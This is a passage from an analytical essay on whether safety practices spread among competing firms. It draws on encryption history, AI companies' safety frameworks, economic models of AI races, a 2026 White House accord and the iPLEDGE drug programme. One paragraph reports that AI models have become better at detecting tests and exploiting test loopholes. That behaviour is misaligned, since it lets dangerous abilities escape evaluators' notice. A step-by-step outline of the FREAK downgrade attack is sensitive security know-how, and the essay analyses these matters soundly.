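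Courts have begun to affect the standard, and their orders can preserve a weaker practice as easily as a stronger one. New Mexico's attorney general used Messenger's encryption as evidence against Meta, and Schneier, in *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption*, repeated the writer Mike Masnick's warning that such cases have bad implications for encryption. If a company can lose money in court for adding encryption, others have a reason not to add it. In August 2026 the judge in the New Mexico case did not change encryption on WhatsApp or Facebook, but ordered that Instagram's removal of encryption stay in place for the five years of the judgment.

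People disagree about whether default encryption does more good than harm, but either way, Signal's influence multiplied the effect by a hundred or more. A firm that hopes others will copy its standard therefore needs to be more certain that the standard is right than a firm choosing only for its own customers.

### How far Signal resembles a restricted product

Signal, which people who hope that safety will spread often take as a model, was safer by design but not restricted in the sense used so far. Anyone could download it and say anything with it. The design mainly protected its users, who gave up almost nothing, so a rival that copied it could advertise the change as an improvement.

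A restriction on an AI model usually protects other people from the user. Someone who wants help writing a computer attack doesn't benefit when the model refuses, and a rival that copies the restriction loses that customer. Police would say that Signal is closer to the opposite of a restricted product, because it removed a check on what users could do to others.

The success of Signal is therefore good evidence that firms will copy safeguards that customers would want if they understood them, such as those that stop an AI agent from deleting their files or leaking their passwords. Competitors have strong commercial reasons to fix such problems once one of them has shown how. The evidence is much weaker for safeguards against weapons development or loss of control, which most customers will never notice.

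### Free certificates and browser warnings

Websites also moved to encryption, but under more pressure from those with power over them. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the system browsers use to fetch web pages, stops others on the network from reading or altering a page on its way to the reader. At the end of 2015, browsers used it for only about 40% of the pages they loaded.

One obstacle was the certificate, a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install and renew them by hand. In December 2015 a non-profit group backed by EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and others opened Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates and lets software install and renew them. By early 2020 it served about 192 million websites with a staff of 13, and the share of pages loaded over HTTPS had reached 81%.

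Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites that remained unencrypted. Google had given encrypted sites a small advantage in search results since 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Shop owners who had never thought about encryption now had customers asking why their sites were unsafe.

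The two changes overlapped, so the national and global totals can't show how much each contributed. Each probably depended on the other. Free certificates make no difference to a site owner who doesn't care about HTTPS, and a browser maker would have had trouble defending a warning that small sites had to pay to remove. Large hosting companies also switched on HTTPS for all their customers at once, which they could do only because certificates had become free and automatic.

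Once everybody has adopted a safeguard, customers can no longer use it to tell who is careful. This happened with HTTPS, because criminals could get free certificates too. Consistent with the earlier findings about reassurance, people took the padlock in the browser as a sign that a site was honest, when it meant only that the connection was private. Google removed the padlock from Chrome in 2023 because, it said, nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) also used HTTPS.

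### Weak encryption that outlived its rule

Bad standards can spread in the same way and can be much harder to remove. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a military good. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, which American intelligence agencies could break. Netscape, the leading browser maker, therefore offered a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. The weak version encrypted messages with 40-bit keys and set up connections with keys of at most 512 bits.

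Websites wanted visitors from both groups, so the makers of server software supported both kinds of encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. The weak modes stayed in the software, and few people thought about them because a browser and a server that both supported strong encryption would normally choose it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which made them choose otherwise:

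1. A browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker on the same network intercepts the request and changes it to ask for "export-grade" encryption.
3. A server that still accepts such requests sends back a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject this key, since it never asked for one, but a bug in several popular browsers makes it accept.
5. The attacker works out the secret half of the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read or change the traffic. Many servers kept using the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could open many connections.

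When the researchers announced the attack, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the weak keys, as did about 12% of the million most popular domains. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that had most wanted foreigners to have weak encryption.

Two months later another group described Logjam, which used the same trick on Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the rules for the connection, so even browsers that followed them correctly were vulnerable. The attack needed a long calculation for each large prime number that servers used, but most of the vulnerable servers shared the same one. After about a week of computing for that prime, an attacker could break each new connection that used it in about a minute. Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most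 popular domains.

These attacks came fifteen years after the rule had lost its purpose, and the victims included people who had never used a weak product, because the weak option was still available. WhatsApp avoided this mistake in 2016. Once the app learned that a contact's phone could handle encryption, it would never again send that contact an unencrypted message, even if the phone later appeared to have gone back to an old version.

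If a company gets others to copy its safeguards, their engineers will also copy its old compromises, especially when removing one might break something for a few customers.

### The Clipper chip

The American government also tried to set a standard that gave users strong encryption while keeping access for the police. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves and listen to the call.

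Clipper was a restricted product in much the same sense as a careful company's AI model. It offered most of what customers wanted, and its limit was meant to protect third parties. Its 80-bit encryption was stronger than the usual commercial standard of the time. The government could not force companies to use it, but hoped to create a market by buying Clipper phones itself.

Hardly anyone else wanted the phones, because people who cared enough about privacy to buy an encrypted phone were unlikely to choose one that the government could unlock. Foreign customers had even less reason to choose one. PGP, a free encryption program without government access, had been circulating since 1991. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could fake the part of the transmission that identified the chip to the police, which kept the encryption working but blocked police access. The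 plan had effectively failed by 1996.

The customers' reason for refusing Clipper is the closest parallel in the history of encryption to the problem facing a restricted AI model. Every buyer had to accept the drawbacks of a feature that protected someone else, and an unrestricted alternative was easy to get. But a well-aimed block on help with biological weapons hardly affects ordinary customers, while every Clipper owner had to trust the government with a key. A narrow restriction therefore has a better chance of spreading than Clipper had, as long as it rarely interferes with legitimate uses.

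### Safety frameworks at AI companies

Anthropic's main example of a race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. These frameworks are published policies that set out which safeguards a company must have in place at each level of model capability. For example, a model that could give someone real help making a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

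| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, 17 months after Anthropic |
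| July 2025 | The European Union publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which makes frameworks compulsory for the largest developers |

Safety frameworks spread quickly among AI companies. No large AI company had one in the summer of 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries, found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

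Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. A non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea and urged other companies to adopt it. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on its own policy by then. Anthropic's published policy probably still helped, because it gave officials and rivals a complete example to debate instead of starting from nothing.

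Meta's framework looks more like a response to governments than to competition. The companies in Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Meta published a week before that summit opened, and several other companies published at about the same time. If competition for customers and staff had been enough to make them publish, so many of them would have had no reason to finish just before the deadline.

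The later rules turned much of this practice into law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It lets each company decide most of what its framework says. The European code gives more detail on how to assess and reduce risks. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to comply with duties in the EU's AI Act that apply whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

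### Copying a document and copying a safeguard

A company can publish a framework without making its models any safer. Frameworks contain many commitments to take a certain precaution if a test finds that a model has a certain ability. A rival can copy this format but choose a higher threshold, a vaguer precaution or a shorter list of dangers. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the danger of losing control of a model, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both addressed in some form. Outside experts can check whether an app uses the Signal Protocol far more easily than they can check whether a company has set its thresholds in the right place.

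xAI illustrates the gap. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and released Grok 4 in July without the usual safety report. It published the final framework in August. That framework was in force when Grok produced the sexualized pictures of real women described earlier, but it focused on catastrophic risks and did not prevent that harm.

There is some evidence that real safeguards have spread too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, though, because its own framework already called for such precautions and the two companies' models were reaching similar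 abilities at about the same time. In 2026 some of Anthropic's rivals also limited access to their models for cybersecurity work.

There is little evidence on how well the frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues describe them as an expansion of commitments, but say that most such measures are still voluntary. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so companies could miss dangerous abilities before release. A company could then follow its policy exactly without adding the safeguard, because the framework requires it only if testing finds the ability.

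Meta had another reason to be slow. At the time, it released its best models with open weights, and filters that run on a company's own servers can't protect a model running on someone else's computer. Anthropic could adopt strong safeguards and keep selling access to Claude as before. Meta might have had to stop releasing its models' weights to offer equally strong protection, so the same standard would have required it to give up far more.

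### Whether the race is too slow

Some critics accept that competition can make AI companies safer but think it works too slowly to rely on. Their main example is the 17 months before Meta published its framework. During that time Meta released several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024, then the most capable open-weight model available. By the time the framework came out, Meta could not recall these models.

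Seventeen months is quick compared with encryption. Messenger took seven years to go from optional to default encryption, and the weak export modes lasted fifteen years after the rule ended. But AI changes faster than messaging did. Bengio and colleagues report that, in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. At that rate, task length grows almost fivefold in 17 months, so the last firm to adopt a safeguard may be applying it to a very different technology.

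Delay also matters more when a single company could cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, five firms each have a 10% chance of causing one, for a combined risk of about 41%. If four of them copy a safeguard that cuts each one's risk to 2%, the combined risk for all five falls to about 17%. The fifth firm's 10% risk is then greater than the other four's combined risk of about 8%. If it also adopts the safeguard, the total falls to just under 10%.

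Defenders can answer that Anthropic never said competition would be enough, and that voluntary practice made legislation easier. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, came two years after the first framework, and legislators could require companies to publish such documents partly because companies had already shown they were able to do so. This is a good argument provided the law keeps improving, because a law that only makes companies follow their own policies will not raise the standard of a company that writes a weak one. The first company to adopt a policy can also weaken it later, as Anthropic has done with parts of its own.

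### What makes a safeguard cheap to copy

In the successful cases, Signal and Let's Encrypt gave away working software, not just advice, and people who used the safer products lost little or nothing. Outsiders could check whether a company had adopted the safeguard, and on the web a few browser makers could make every site that hadn't adopted it look bad. Where copying was slow or failed, the safeguard threatened a source of revenue, forced a company to rebuild its product or meant charging customers for someone else's protection. The weak export modes survived because removing them risked breaking something, while the harm from keeping them was invisible.

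AI safeguards fall somewhere in the middle on most of these points, and companies can change where they fall on some of them. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against misuse, raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but increased the computing needed to run it by almost 24%. A later version reduced the extra computing to about 1%, which leaves rivals little excuse for rejecting such filters, though they might reasonably have balked at 24%. Karnofsky thought safety measures could spread this way once they became cheap.

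No company has the power over AI developers that browser makers had over websites. Cloud providers and large business customers could perhaps demand particular safeguards, but cloud providers also build or invest in AI models, and business customers care most about risks to themselves. Pressure to reduce dangers to everyone else is most likely to come from governments, as the rush to publish before the Paris summit suggests.

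Non-profit groups ran Signal and Let's Encrypt, and they lost nothing when others used their work. But a commercial firm that attracts customers and staff by being safer loses that advantage once its rivals catch up. It therefore has a reason to publish its policy, which advertises its caution, and to keep secret the engineering that would let rivals become as safe.

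## How rivals adjust their speed and safety

When a careful firm joins a race, its rivals may change how fast they work and how much they spend on safety, even if they copy nothing it does. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT is one example, but such cases are few and hard to interpret, so economists have mostly studied these responses with mathematical models. The models can show what must be true for a careful firm to make its rivals slower or safer, though they can't establish how AI companies will behave.

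Most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no firm could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Trading safety for speed

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

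Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The safest the leader can be without losing its place is therefore:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader's safety would rise to 0.8 if the enmity were halved, or fall to 0.2 if the lead were halved instead.

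A newcomer close behind the leader makes this race more dangerous because all the teams in the model are equally hostile to one another. But the pursuer's hostility is what limits the leader's safety, so a newcomer that would rather lose to a safe rival than win dangerously would put less pressure on the leader, provided the leader knew of and believed in that preference. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that firms might have this preference if arriving first is not a great advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they care about.

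Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed the same incentives without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other and share the gains from cooperation and the losses from its failure. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and gains little by refusing when others cooperate.

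### Helping the more careful firm

Armstrong and his coauthors' teams differ only in capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also let firms differ in how seriously they take safety. Each firm buys compute, the processing power that AI development needs, and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p rises with the compute spent on it, Xₚ. Safety s rises with the compute spent on safety, Xₛ, but may fall as performance improves, because a more powerful system can be harder to make safe:

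p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β how quickly its results grow as spending rises. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means nine to one against a disaster, or a 10% risk. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' total performance, so a firm that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm suffers a loss.

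In this model, more money can make everyone less safe even if nobody's attitude changes. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, those odds fall by about 29%. A careful company could have this effect by persuading investors to put more money into the whole industry.

Jensen and his coauthors considered two ways the firms' risks could combine. In one, any firm can cause a disaster, so their risks combine as in the earlier calculation of catastrophic risk. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total risk is an average of the firms' risks, weighted by their chances of winning.

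To study what happens when a careful firm gains strength, the researchers halved the price one firm paid for compute. They counted a firm as safety-conscious if it believed safety was expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two firms' beliefs differ enough, giving the safety-conscious firm cheaper compute improves safety more than giving it to its rival. But helping a firm that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely.

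As a simplified example, suppose two firms have equal chances of winning and the careless one has a 50% risk of disaster. If the careful firm gets help, its chance of winning rises to 70%. The careless firm then cuts corners to catch up, which raises its risk to 60%.

| Careful firm's own risk | Who can cause a disaster | Total risk before help | Total risk after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Only the winner | 27.5% | 21.5% |
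| 40% | Only the winner | 45% | 46% |
| 5% | Either firm | 52.5% | 62% |

When the careful firm is much safer than its rival, its better chance of winning lowers the risk more than the rival's extra carelessness raises it. When the firms are closer in safety, it matters less who wins, and the rival's extra carelessness has the larger effect. If either firm can cause a disaster, the rival's carelessness adds just as much risk when the rival loses as when it wins. The total risk would still rise to 60% even if the careful firm used the help to eliminate its own risk.

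The result also depends on what makes a firm careful. Jensen and colleagues tried another definition, in which the careful firm expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many assumptions, helping the less careful firm was then better. Help takes some competitive pressure off that firm and lets it spend more on safety, while the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to keep up, even without help. This finding weakens the case for funding a lab because its founders fear disaster more than their competitors do.

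Very large amounts of help have a different effect. If one firm's compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can be extremely safe. A careful firm could therefore reduce the danger if it had an overwhelming lead, even if it would increase the danger with a modest market share. Karnofsky's hope that a careful lab could use a lead of several months for safety research fits a firm with such a lead better than one that merely keeps up.

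These findings come from calculations with many combinations of input values, not from general proofs. The number of firms in the model is also fixed, so the findings apply to the entry of a new firm only by analogy. Cheaper compute strengthens an existing competitor, whereas a new firm adds competition and also another source of danger if every firm can cause a disaster.

### More firms, or one firm's promise

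Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

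The fixed pool reasonably describes a newcomer that hires its rivals' researchers and rents chips they would otherwise have used. A newcomer that brings in new investment also adds resources. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is below a critical size, and to lose from it when the market is larger, though they still race.

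Firms may join a race they expect to leave them worse off because staying out would not protect them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda as saying that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to release AI systems as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off.

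In the model, the premise that the product is coming anyway is true only because every firm relies on it. The models therefore support both Karnofsky's claim that one firm's withdrawal might achieve little and his critics' objection to that reasoning.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors argue that if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. One plausible reason is that companies have less to fear from losing to a safer rival, so they gain less by rushing to beat it. UChicago Harris reports that a government project prioritizing safety over speed could have a similar effect by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

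In this model, a private company that enters as a cautious competitor adds a firm, which pushes the others toward speed, but it may also make a commitment that slows them down. A public project has an advantage because it doesn't need to win customers to survive and can more easily persuade rivals that it will stay slow. The researchers say only that commitments and cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments", so neither result is a general argument for adding a cautious company.

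### What one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between one lab slowing down and all labs slowing down. In its model, three identical labs race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize but less time to learn how to make its models safe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

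| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

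The first row contains inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. The other rows are results that depend on his further assumptions, not estimates of the real chance of a catastrophe. When Gan assumed a 25% risk for the race, the common rule lowered it to 3.8%.

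The model is more useful for explaining why labs race. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. The reduction it requires in cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger during the takeoff, is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the loss to a lab from waiting a month, which Gan sets at 0.25%. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so each lab would need a reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month's delay. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

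The first term is higher than 0.25% because each lab bears only a third of the loss from the danger it adds. The second term comes from each lab's hope of taking the prize from the others. The labs as a group gain nothing from this competition, since one of them will win the prize at any speed.

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's tiny research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if all three followed the rule. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

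An 18-point reduction from one lab's decision would still be a large benefit. But the reduction is measured against a world in which that same lab races, so it doesn't show whether the lab should have entered the industry. The last two rows of the table are closer to that question, and in them the risk rises with each extra lab. However, the labs in those rows are all equally reckless, and no row describes a careful lab entering alongside careless ones. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at any given common pace does not depend on the number of labs.

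The 69-month figure also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, making it nearly 3,000 times greater by the end. At that point, 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. This assumption is open to some doubt, because labs that had almost stopped improving their models for years might struggle to pay for that growth. If they did, the common rule would take longer than 69 months, and the labs in the model would be less willing to accept it.

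Gan also found that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if every lab published its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would not help it win the prize, and each lab's discoveries would raise the danger at every lab, including its own. Gan acknowledges that delayed or partial publication would not slow labs in this way, and Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing such work still makes sense if publication mainly helps rivals catch up. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to the published findings.

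### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
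3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of later legislation ("it may make sense to codify these steps"). It sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still has as much to gain from speeding up. He accepts that audits could make labs do more safety work, and illustrates this by raising every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its compute. The risk in the race falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also increase their research share to 75%, the most their other spending allows. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%.

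When Gan instead assumes that safety research is more productive, racing labs cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit by going faster. If a careful company gives away its safety discoveries to help, its rivals may therefore speed up, although in these calculations most of the benefit remains.

Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from his assumption that the accord doesn't change research spending. In practice, an auditor who found a serious problem could delay a release and so affect speed. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. Still, the accord doesn't require a company to wait, and Gan is right that putting the same four layers into law would not change that. A binding limit on speed would raise competition-law questions, because rivals would be agreeing to restrain their own development.

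### Releasing early or testing first

Companies can also race by selling a system before they finish testing it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modeled this choice over two periods. Each of two firms can release its AI system in the first period or spend that period on beta testing, which may reveal that the system is unsafe. Releasing a system always reveals whether it is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If it is safe, a firm that released early keeps more than half the market when the other firm releases later.

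The gain from going first depends on how likely both systems are to be safe, because the firms compete only if both are. AI companies use similar methods, so their systems tend to share the same faults. Choi and his coauthors found that this similarity can intensify the race, because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, which makes a head start more valuable.

For example, suppose each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe and a firm's liability would be three times the profit from serving the whole market for one period. Testing is perfect, the firms' risks are moderately correlated, and the early firm keeps 75% of the market. The model then gives these expected profits for one firm:

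| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Firm releases now | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Both firms do best if both test first, and neither would then gain by releasing early. But if one releases early, the other does better by releasing too, which gives it 0.30 instead of 0.25. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the early firm kept 90% of the market, each would release immediately whatever it expected the other to do, but if it kept only 60%, each would wait.

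In the middle case, one company's early release can lead the other to rush, even though both would have been content to wait. The timing of a careful firm's entry can therefore matter more than its product's safety. This fits Amodei's fear that releasing the first Claude would set off a race.

The reaction can be the opposite when testing is poor and the systems share nearly all their faults. The second firm then learns more from the first firm's release than from its own tests, so it has a reason to wait while the first takes the risk. For some levels of risk, exactly one firm releases early in equilibrium. If that firm decides to wait, the other has a reason to release early instead.

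In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This assumption is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an open-weight model or a system that has escaped its developer's control. When a mistake is permanent, one firm's release is no longer a low-risk experiment from which everyone can learn.

### Whether restraint invites restraint

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan found that they slow down only partly, and Choi and his coauthors found that one firm's patience can make the other either wait or release its product. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the firms can see and whether they can respond to it.

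Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period. They cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, so the only question is how the rival's restraint changes their own chances of the prize. This has two opposing effects. A lab whose rival has slowed has a better chance of winning, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more labs, extra speed also becomes more effective at raising its chances. Starting from an equal race, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if:

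Π/B > N × (N − 2)

Rivals respond to one lab's restraint with some restraint of their own only if the prize, Π, is large enough relative to B, the amount each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is below the threshold, they speed up. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so restraint always prompts some restraint. With three, the prize must exceed 3B. Gan assumes a prize of exactly 3B, so a small change by one lab has no effect on rivals in his main case. With four, the prize must exceed 8B. Adding a careful lab to a race could therefore make it harder for that lab's restraint to prompt restraint in the others.

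Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous racing is:

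- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit, a firm expects 0.40 if both firms slow down and about 0.345 if both race. If it has a slight lead and slows down while its rival keeps racing, it expects 0.340. Each firm would therefore prefer that both slow down, but slowing down raises its expected profit only if its rival also slows down. Restraint can hold when the hazard is between the two limits because a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race as well.

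Even when restraint works, the leader loses its lead. If it slows down, its rival keeps racing until it catches up, and only then do both slow down. A careful company that is behind has no lead to give up, and pausing doesn't reduce the danger, which in this model comes only from the most advanced firm. This supports keeping a careful lab at the frontier more than having one follow at a distance.

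The rival must also be able to see the restraint. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a large lead before anyone reacts. Karnofsky suggests that a careful lab might keep a lead private and sell only what others already sell. If it did, its rivals could not tell whether it was pacing or secretly racing, and would have reason to assume it was racing. The White House accord does little about this, since it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

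Armstrong and his coauthors reached the opposite conclusion, that the danger can increase as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterward. A team that knows the race is close sees only that cutting a little safety might win it. When firms can keep adjusting, they can use the same information to match each other's restraint.

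In the earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or strongly suspect that their rivals would never stop, both may race until disaster strikes. When firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can hurt, because it makes each firm prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

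In the July model, a careful firm can also increase danger without ever leading the race. With prompt detection, the technology always advances at least as far as a single firm would take it. It can go further with two firms if a rival's progress makes each step forward more valuable to the leader. A careful firm that stopped early would add no danger of its own in the model, but it could still push the leader past the point where the leader would otherwise have stopped.

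There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which supports the idea that restraint can be mutual. But participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A careful company that overtakes its rivals may therefore provoke more risk-taking than one that stays level with them. The game was simplified, though, and a company's board may react differently.

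The leaders of the main AI companies describe a situation much like the middle range of the September model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, as Fudenberg and Koh note, Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. If they meant it, the main obstacle is that each company doubts the others would follow. A careful company at the frontier could help by slowing down in a way its rivals can verify, but it would have to be willing to let them catch up.

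## Whether the firm and its restrictions stay strict

Entry keeps lowering total harm only if the company keeps its restrictions. In the earlier example where half of the entrant's 400 users came from rivals, entry lowered total harm by 1,200 units. If the company later drops its restrictions and its product becomes as harmful as the others, the same entry raises total harm by 400 × (10 − 5), or 2,000 units. If these are yearly figures, three years without restrictions cancel the benefit of five years with them. The unrestricted product might draw more of its users from rivals, but even if all of them came from rivals, entry would leave total harm unchanged.

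The obvious danger is that commercial pressure will lead a company to loosen a restriction. A company can also keep a restriction that barely changes what its customers do, or keep one mainly because it handicaps competitors.

### iPLEDGE and pregnancies on isotretinoin

Roche's education program about the risk of birth defects from its acne drug Accutane (generic name isotretinoin) later gave way to a stricter program called SMART. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that SMART had limited success, so the FDA asked for something more rigorous. The drug's four manufacturers responded with iPLEDGE, which took effect in 2006. Everyone who prescribes, dispenses, distributes or takes the drug must register. A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, two forms of contraception (or a declaration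 of abstinence) and another negative test every month. The pharmacist can't hand over the drug until the system authorizes it. SMART had similar requirements, but people checked the test results by hand.

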